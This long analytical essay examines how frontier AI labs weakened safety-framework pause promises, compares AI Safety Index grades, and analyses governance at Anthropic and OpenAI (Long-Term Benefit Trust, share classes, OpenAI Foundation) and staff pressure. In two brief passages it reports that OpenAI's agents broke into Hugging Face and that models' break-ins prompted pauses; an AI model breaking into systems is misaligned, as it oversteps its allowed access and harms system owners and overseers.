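Version 3.1, from April 2026, still requires a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. It now covers manipulation, misalignment and high-risk uses inside the company, and it adds a lower tier of capabilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. It also recommends stronger protection against theft for models that could automate AI research than for models that could help with weapons.

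Meta published its first framework in early 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The first called for Meta to stop development if a model posed a critical risk that Meta could not reduce. The new one keeps the critical category, but a reviewer thought Meta had also backed away from pausing development. The new framework covers loss of control for the first time and describes tests for cyberattack abilities in some detail, but it discloses no specific performance thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It covers only catastrophes that nobody could cause in the same way without general-purpose AI, so it excludes models that only make an existing danger cheaper to cause or more common.

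xAI had less of a promise to break. Its framework of August 2025 says that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks a particular test reveals, and it doesn't say who decides.

| Company and version in mid-2026 | Removed or weakened | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Promise to pause regardless of rivals; fixed lists of safeguards for future models | Risk Reports, public roadmap, outside review of those reports in some cases |
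| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Requirements that did not depend on rivals | Reports on how well safeguards work; conditions for any adjustment |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Earlier pause commitments, according to a reviewer | Manipulation, misalignment, internal use, a lower warning tier |
| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Earlier pause commitments, according to a reviewer | Loss of control, more detailed analysis of threats |

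Companies have mostly added commitments to study or disclose dangers and dropped promises to stop because of them. Disclosure can still change behaviour, as it seems to have done at listed coal mines. Karnofsky says colleagues at Anthropic already hesitate to weaken a safeguard because they would have to explain the change in the next report. But a report restrains a company only if readers can tell that something is wrong and can penalise the company for it.

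### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 index compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Ownership in June 2026 | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
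|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | Private, controlled by a non-profit | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | Listed, founder-controlled | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | Listed | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a listed company | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed that month | F (0.65) | D |
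| DeepSeek | Private, founder-controlled | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Private | F (0.33) | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The changes were rather different, since Anthropic removed a general promise while OpenAI added an exception to one. Still, anyone can check the finding by comparing the old and new texts, so it depends less on the reviewers' judgment than the grades do.

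The institute is an advocate as well as an evaluator. It publishes the index to create "reputational pressure" against commercial incentives, according to its own summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey, and xAI failed to answer it for the first time.

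Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. More generally, the institute relies mostly on what companies publish and can't verify their claims. For instance, it has almost no information on how well companies protect their models from theft. A company that writes careful documents will therefore score higher than an equally safe company that doesn't.

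The loss of the pause promises also had little apparent effect on the grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10 and Google DeepMind 1.76, and all three scored slightly higher in 2026. The comparison is rough because the indicators have changed, but a company can evidently improve its score by disclosing more, even if it drops some of its promises.

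### Listed, private and founder-controlled companies

The scores give little evidence that public shareholders make AI companies less safe, because the gap between private and listed companies depends on how xAI is classified. If xAI counts as private, because SpaceX listed only that month, the five private companies average 1.28 and the four listed ones 1.27. If xAI counts as listed, the averages are 1.44 for private companies and 1.15 for listed ones.

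The evidence on founder control is just as inconclusive. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Liang Wenfeng control Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, which average 0.81, against 1.51 for the other six companies. But the founders of Google and Anthropic also hold a majority of votes in their companies. Counting those two labs as founder-controlled reverses the result, with averages of 1.42 for that group and 1.09 for the rest.

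The two highest scores belong to private companies. Since five of the nine companies were private, there would be a 28% chance of this even if the scores had nothing to do with ownership. The companies also differ in size, nationality and the laws they must follow, and Anthropic has recruited people on its reputation for safety since it began. Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of ownership from these other differences.

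AI companies don't need to be listed on a stock market to weaken their safety commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic did so while they were private, and Google DeepMind and Meta did so after Google and Meta had been listed for many years. A listing could still speed up this erosion, and Anthropic's first Risk Reports and policy revisions as a listed company will be better evidence of whether it does than any comparison of grades.

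### Why the promises weakened

Competition is the best-supported explanation for the changes, because the companies' own documents mention it. OpenAI's exception applies when another company releases a risky system. Anthropic's policy describes a "collective action" problem and makes its strongest promises depend on what its competitors do. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change in Anthropic's policy to competitive pressure. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought this explanation left a lot out but didn't seem wrong.

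Bad design also explains part of Anthropic's revision. Its thresholds were hard to measure, and Karnofsky had pushed for changes for about a year. But if unclear thresholds had been the only problem, Anthropic would have written clearer ones, or appointed someone else to judge them, and kept its promise to stop. Design flaws explain the new reports and roadmap much better than they explain a promise that lapses when a rival catches up. They are weakest as an explanation of what happened to OpenAI's computing pledge, since the company could have fixed the vague wording by publishing a schedule.

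There is little direct evidence that investors asked for any of these changes. Anthropic submitted its draft filing for a listing just over three months after it dropped its promise to pause, and a promise that might oblige a company to stop developing its main product would worry buyers of its shares. The timing is consistent with investor pressure, but Karnofsky's account also fits the evidence. Investor and competitive pressure are also hard to separate, because a lab that falls behind its rivals will find it harder to raise money. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested a practical test for investors, in which a company's finance chief calculates what a 90-day delay would cost before the company approves a launch. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the written power to pause is worth very little.

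Governments may have influenced the wording through both inaction and pressure. Anthropic complained that they had done too little, leaving it to bear the disadvantages of caution alone. Its dispute with the Pentagon peaked the same week that version 3.0 of its safety policy came out, but the dispute concerned military use, and work on the rewrite had begun long before.

California, New York and Illinois passed laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that could face penalties for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Anthropic now keeps its legal obligations in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while its voluntary policy deals with threats to civilisation as a whole. No company has said that the new laws made it cut its voluntary promises.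 If the laws did have that effect, they replaced some ambitious commitments that a company could drop at any time with narrower ones that a state can enforce.

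## Trusts, foundations and charters meant to outlast a listing

The labs could easily weaken their safety policies because their leaders can rewrite them. A corporate charter is harder to change, and it determines who can dismiss those leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set themselves up so that ordinary shareholders can't choose most of the directors. How well this protects safety depends on who chooses the directors instead, and on what those people can do when the chief executive disagrees with them.

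### What the law asks of a public benefit corporation

Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out this duty on its first page. The law doesn't specify how much weight each of the three should get. If a three-month delay would make a model safer but cost shareholders $20 billion, the directors may approve it, or they may reject it because they put more weight on returns or on the good the model would do for its users. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described this kind of latitude as "wiggle room".

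A court would be unlikely to overrule either decision. Under the Delaware statute, directors meet the balancing duty if they are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Owning company shares doesn't count as a conflict by itself.

Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, though people harmed by a model may have other claims against the company. The shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, at least $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing made such lawsuits much easier to bring, because 2% of the company was worth about $30 billion at the offer price. At the closing price on 20 November, $2 million bought about 22,500 shares. A small foundation worried about AI safety could afford that, but so could an investor who thinks Anthropic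 is too cautious, and both would face the same lenient standard in court.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public or change their incentives. Delaware requires only a report to shareholders every two years on how the company has pursued its public benefit. Anthropic has promised one every year, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* ends with a commentary from the trustees. But the company sets its own goals in the report and judges its own progress towards them.

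### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic divides money and votes among five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
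| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Class F share lets the founders choose the three directors the trust doesn't. Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without diluting that share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, pointed out that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how the founders vote. He also quoted the filing's warning that owners of Class A shares usually can't change the result of a shareholder vote.

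The public's votes could still matter if the founders disagreed. When no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If three of the seven founders backed a cautious candidate for the board, three backed a more commercial one and the seventh abstained, public shareholders could decide the election. A serious dispute about safety is one of the likelier reasons for such a split, so investors might gain influence when it would matter most for safety.

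Anthropic's large business partners have almost no votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in Class N. But suppliers have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Google, for example, could provide another $10 billion if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Zinner found no sign that a supplier had used such rights to pressure the company.

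### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, set up to pursue a goal rather than to benefit particular people, as most trusts are. Its goal is to make sure that the company balances profit with its public mission. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust could at first elect one of five directors and was due to elect a majority as time passed and the company raised more money.

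The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, and they elect their successors after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. The board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

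*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives their directors a chance to object.

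The trust has lost some of its expertise in AI safety. Its first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jason Matheny, who ran RAND. Both have left, and Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. For a time, the only trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, thought this group covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, and the fifth seat was still empty when Anthropic listed. Mowshowitz similarly thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Trustees can notice that executives are hiding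 a problem without being alignment researchers, but those who can't assess technical evidence have to rely on other people's judgment, often that of the staff they are supposed to oversee.

The trust's majority on the board is also fragile. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, when his seat was still vacant. The trust had three directors, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and the other three were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The charter at that time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so for more than four months he could have won any vote in which the trust's directors all opposed the other three.

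Filling the vacancy only partly solves the problem. Zinner and Sharma both noted that one of the trust's four seats needs additional approval, so the trust can freely fill only three, one short of a majority.

### Who can enforce the trust, and who can end it

Many of the trust's rules were not public until shortly before the listing. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, called the trust opaque on 22 October, when Anthropic was already trying to attract investors. Four days later, the company published the trust agreement in its filing.

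The agreement makes it very hard for outside shareholders to enforce the trust's terms in court. According to Sharma, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the voting power, excluding the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own. They must have held it for at least a year and keep it until the lawsuit ends. Amazon's 14.6% stake does not count toward the 10% because its shares carry no votes. If voting shares make up half of Anthropic's first-day value of about $1.75 trillion, a 10% holding would cost about $87 billion. Investors who bought shares at the listing could not meet the one-year requirement before November 2027, even if they pooled their holdings.

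The trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement. This works well if someone outside the trust tries to obstruct it, but badly if the trustees neglect their own duties, for instance by leaving a board seat empty for years. The company and the founders might be happy with a passive trust, and almost nobody else could take the matter to court.

Published accounts of how shareholders could end Anthropic's trust seem to contradict each other. In 2023, the company said that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required share would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic gave no figure, though people often cite 85%. In June 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) still said a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove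 its directors. But in November, NPR reported that dissolving the trust would require approval from all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders.

Anthropic most likely changed the rules for the listing. If so, the change makes the trust harder for investors to end but easier for the founders to end. Under the old rule, investors with enough votes could end the trust even if some founders objected. Now a single founder can prevent that. But if all seven founders want to end the trust, they need only a simple majority of the shareholders' votes, not a supermajority.

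NPR does not say whether the Class F share counts towards that majority. If it does, the founders could end the trust by themselves. However, Mowshowitz wrote that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees", which suggests that they need other people's votes. The founders' and employees' shares are together worth at least $370 billion, probably less than half of the voting stock, so the founders might also need votes from some outside investors.

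### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has more power over OpenAI than the trust has over Anthropic. It can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. It owns 26% of the business, but its control over the directors doesn't depend on the size of that stake.

The foundation's powers date from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to oppose the change on conditions set out in a memorandum. Delaware's attorney general also reviewed the restructuring. One condition modifies the usual balancing duty by requiring the commercial company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. This comes closer than ordinary public benefit law to requiring a costly safety decision, although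 directors could still argue that a quick release serves the mission.

The memorandum also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee stop a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no general power to stop releases.

Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, which they are supposed to supervise. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Christiano is a director of the foundation and attends the commercial company's board meetings without a vote.

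The foundation also gains from OpenAI's growth. Its interest in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. A delay that lowered this value by 2% would cost it more than $3 billion that it could otherwise spend on charitable work. Even directors with no shares might hesitate to approve such a delay. Anthropic's trustees don't face this conflict, because their special share has no claim on profits.

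Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, doubts that the agreement with the attorneys general will last. He told Gioino he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the terms because they made it hard to list at a reasonable price. But he thought OpenAI's much-criticised removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement mattered little, since the foundation kept its veto on safety matters.

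### A three-month delay that the chief executive opposes

Suppose each company's safety staff want three more months to test a new model, and the chief executive wants to release it now.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the delay | Safety staff or the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides at first | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person he designates |
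| Who can overrule the chief executive | The board; the trust directly in one special case | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee; the board |
| Who can replace the directors | The trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | The foundation (all seats) |
| Who can go to court | The trustees, the company, the founders' company and very large shareholders over the trust; smaller shareholders over the balancing duty | California's attorney general over the memorandum; shareholders with 2% over the balancing duty |

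At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the release decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the company's safety policy. Sharma asked how the company would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the trust. Frazier also looked for an answer in the prospectus, and told Stokel-Walker he hadn't seen an explicit rule that such decisions go to the board. The officer could refuse to approve the release and take the matter to the board, but might be reluctant to defy a chief executive who is also a founder.

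The board could order a delay, since it supervises management and can dismiss the chief executive. But if the three directors chosen by the founders sided with a chief executive who wanted to release the model, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote for the delay. One doubter or empty seat among the four would prevent a majority. The trustees could then replace directors who had voted for the release, but finding new ones takes time, and the model might be on sale before they arrived.

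The trust has a direct veto in one situation. If the case for releasing a model relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the safety policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report. Companies in a race are likely to use this argument, so the veto could be valuable. But the executives who write the report could avoid the veto by basing their case on the quality of their safeguards instead. The veto also comes from the safety policy rather than the charter, and Anthropic has revised that policy several times this year.

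OpenAI has a more direct way to stop a release than Anthropic does. Its Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the decision. If they reject a delay, the Safety and Security Committee can still impose one without a vote of the commercial company's board. Releasing the model anyway would break an agreement with a state government, which has lawyers and investigators to enforce it, whereas only private parties can enforce Anthropic's trust.

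OpenAI's committee needs to know about the problem in time, however, and it gets most of its information from the company. It also belongs to the foundation, whose board could presumably replace members who became too troublesome. The events of November 2023 showed that a legal right does little good if the staff would rather leave than accept its use. The committee could ask for a three-month delay without firing anyone, though, which should make a revolt less likely.

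A shortage of cash would be a weak argument against the delay at Anthropic. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of the company's commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is roughly $18 billion a quarter. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale. Even with no revenue for three months, it could make that quarter's payments more than six times over, and it would still be selling its older models. Anthropic could currently afford to wait by Sharma's test, which is whether a 90-day delay would cause a financial crisis. The chief executive's real objections would more likely be losing customers to a rival and disappointing investors.

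### Mission guardians and the Ben & Jerry's case

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, study "mission guardians", people who can override investors to protect a company's purpose. They argue that guardians can harm investors and still defeat the mission they are meant to protect. Gioino reported the paper's main points and interviewed Fried.

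When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could override it to protect the brand's social mission. The board's members chose their own successors. In 2021, they announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected. Counter-boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold nearly $1 billion of pension fund holdings. Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the following months.

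In 2022, Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's independent board and gave the brand's Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, so the board's actions led to the outcome it had wanted to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business so that the board could not impose such costs on it again.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who fired Altman in 2023 thought they couldn't trust him to run the company safely. He is still in charge, but most of those directors are gone, and several prominent safety researchers have also left. Fried argues that the directors' attempt to increase safety seems to have reduced it.

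The comparison helps explain why guardians often fail. They have the formal power to make a decision, but people who control money, staff or customers can then make that decision too damaging to keep. Guardians who foresee this may never use their power, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether they were holding back or were satisfied with the company.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The ice cream dispute can't explain all of Unilever's loss, because its shares also fell sharply in January 2022, after investors learned of its attempt to buy the drugmaker GSK's consumer health business. Ben & Jerry's mission also involved a political conflict that deeply divided its customers. A three-month delay to fix a dangerous model would probably attract more public sympathy, especially if the trustees could describe the danger clearly.

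Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. A broader definition would include more successful cases, such as the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls about three-quarters of the votes in the listed Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk while owning little more than a quarter of its shares. In late 2025, it used this control to replace much of the company's board, mainly because it wanted a faster commercial recovery. A foundation can therefore keep control of a listed company for decades, but this is easier when its aims mostly match those of other shareholders. The Danish case doesn't show whether a foundation would give up large profits for safety.

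Fried considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because investors could end the trust. He argued that this kill switch would constrain the trustees, who would avoid anything investors strongly disliked. People who fear investor pressure would see the same feature as a defect, since it lets investors discourage caution without voting. Fried's argument also depends on a rule that has since changed. Investors can now end the trust only if every founder agrees, so trustees have less reason to fear investors and more reason to fear the founders.

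### Founders as a shield and as a threat

Roberto Tallarita, also of Harvard Law School, described to NPR how the founders might use this power. If the trustees wanted to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, he thinks the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Both groups own a lot of stock, so a delay could lose them money.

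The founders might not have to dissolve the trust. If the trustees knew that all seven would vote to end it, they might settle for two weeks of tests instead of two months. But any founder who agreed with the trustees could block the dissolution, and several founders have spent years working on AI safety. The trust is therefore weakest when all the founders are wrongly confident in the same model.

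The opposing view is that founder control protects safety from the stock market. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes partly to insulate them from outside shareholders. Ordinary shareholders who disliked a delay couldn't vote the founders out, and an activist fund couldn't take over the board by buying Class A stock. Popular AI similarly argued that founder control could protect long-term research from demands for quicker returns.

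Founder control has become common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cited data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the first three years after listing, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Investors may therefore lose little by giving up their votes. But the founders of very promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so the structure may not have caused the higher returns. The figures also don't measure safety.

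Founder control protects caution only when the founders want to be cautious. If Dario Amodei decided to withhold a model, public shareholders could do little except sell their shares or bring a weak lawsuit. On the day of the listing, he promised to pace AI development, taking "as long as is necessary to have confidence" in its safety. The structure makes that promise easier to keep, but it would also protect him from everyone except the trust's four directors if he wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was dangerous. It also does nothing about competition from other labs.

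The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces what they personally stand to gain from a risky release. They still have an interest in a high share price, because it determines how much their charities receive.

Fried argues that a structure should be judged over decades, with less agreeable successors in mind. The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Public shareholders would then elect three directors, and the trust would still choose four, because its share has no expiry date. The trustees would become the main protection against market pressure. They would have to oversee a company whose founders had made the most important decisions for years, and they might never have overruled a chief executive.

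## Staff as a check on their employers

Like directors and trustees, a lab's researchers and engineers can resist its chief executive. They can refuse an assignment, resign, criticise the company in public or join a rival. Because the lab depends on them, managers may change a policy to keep them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders neglected safety and couldn't be trusted with such powerful technology.

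Suppose a lab stands to gain $300 million from a project that 100 of its researchers oppose, and each departure would cost it $10 million in delays and recruiting. The lab should drop the project if it expects more than 30 of them to leave. If AI tools cut the cost of a departure to $5 million, that threshold rises to 60. At $2 million, the project is profitable even if all 100 leave.

The threat to leave works only if researchers are scarce, enough of them agree, and the company can't easily replace what it loses. Agreement is hard to reach because each person who resigns gives up a job, while everyone who shares the concern benefits if the company backs down. A Google DeepMind researcher quoted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that staff leverage had never been "very direct" and came from pointing out a problem and making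 a controversial project too much trouble to continue.

The best-known case of staff changing their employer's conduct was at Google in 2018. Thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. But Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, and Google removed the promise from its public website in February 2025.

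### Departures from OpenAI

OpenAI has lost safety staff repeatedly since 2024. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left, including co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said the resignations had decimated the group working on AGI safety.

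OpenAI has also closed or split up four teams whose work concerned safety or the company's mission.

| Team | Purpose | Closed | What happened around the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | May 2024 | Both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing for the arrival of AGI | October 2024 | Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned; other departments absorbed the team |
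| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity | February 2026 | Its seven staff moved to other teams; its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and later left |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from new models | August 2026 | OpenAI divided the team's work among other groups |

OpenAI's seven-person Mission Alignment team was a poor substitute for Superalignment, the research group it had closed after pledging it a fifth of its computing power. The Next Web described Mission Alignment as Superalignment's successor, but the new team's job was to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

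OpenAI split up its Preparedness team within weeks of disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The team existed to anticipate exactly that kind of event, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", CTech reported. He may be right, since safety staff who work beside the developers can catch problems earlier. But they may also find it harder to object if they answer to the people who want to launch the model.

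Several senior people left at around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Achiam; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, the former safety team leader; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. The list doesn't show that they all left in protest.

This record probably understates staff influence, because outsiders notice a resignation but not a plan that managers dropped to prevent one. Still, resigning has a serious drawback as a form of pressure, because each departing safety researcher leaves the company with one fewer cautious employee, and the people who stay may be more comfortable with its choices.

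### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The letter that Dempsey considered the high point of staff power came out in late February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. Its signatories asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the use of their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder reported an early count of 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that the total had reached almost 900 by 10 March.

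The signatories understood that they faced a coordination problem. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes them accusing the government of making each company fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". A company that knows its rival's staff are also opposed has less reason to fear that the rival will take the contract. But employees could promise only their own opposition, and executives signed the contracts.

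OpenAI agreed to a deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, although Sam Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits. A research scientist at OpenAI wrote that he didn't think the deal "was worth it". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work, resigned. Customers protested too, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's app chart. Within days, Altman told staff that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and that OpenAI was renegotiating it, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026).

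Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections* (2026) reported that the new wording barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. Military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate contract change to use OpenAI's services. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the surveillance terms a significant improvement, but noted that they did not address autonomous weapons. Staff and customers had won roughly half of what the letter asked for, but because both were angry at the same time, nobody can say how much each contributed.

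Google gave its employees much less. In late April, it signed a contract for classified work on the same day that more than 600 employees sent its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a protest letter. It also agreed to adjust its models' safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI had kept control of its own, according to The Decoder. The contract states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without suitable human oversight, but legal experts doubted that this wording was binding. A Google spokeswoman said the company remained committed to those limits, as IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal* reported. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher who had tried for two months to prevent the deal, resigned in July.

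Early on, more than three times as many Google employees as OpenAI employees had signed the letter, so the number of signatures doesn't explain the difference. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, suggests some better explanations. After Project Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and some staff never heard about the new deal or the letter opposing it. Layoffs had also made people more cautious about losing their jobs. The race to the bottom weakened employees' position further, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms by April and Google could argue that refusing would put it at a disadvantage.

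### A resignation at Anthropic

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He had previously worked at OpenAI. His post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity* (2026). He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared that it would have to if the race continued.

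Two senior colleagues publicly supported the Anthropic researcher who resigned, but did not resign themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

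Staff elsewhere were organising more quietly. About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google told the New York Times about encrypted chats and private dinners, according to a summary of its report in Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). Some of the employees had urged their executives to pause development.

These efforts may have had some effect. Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training partly in response to staff concern, of which the July statement on pacing was the clearest sign. But break-ins by their models gave both companies another obvious reason to pause, and OpenAI started training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Amodei published his essay on pacing within a week of Coxon's resignation, but he had already signed the July statement, so he needed little persuading.

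### Do only star researchers matter?

One of Dempsey's readers argued that safety researchers never had any leverage, because labs fund their work only to please the star researchers who make models more powerful. OpenAI's record fits the claim about leverage fairly well. It let one safety team after another go, and investors kept offering it money.

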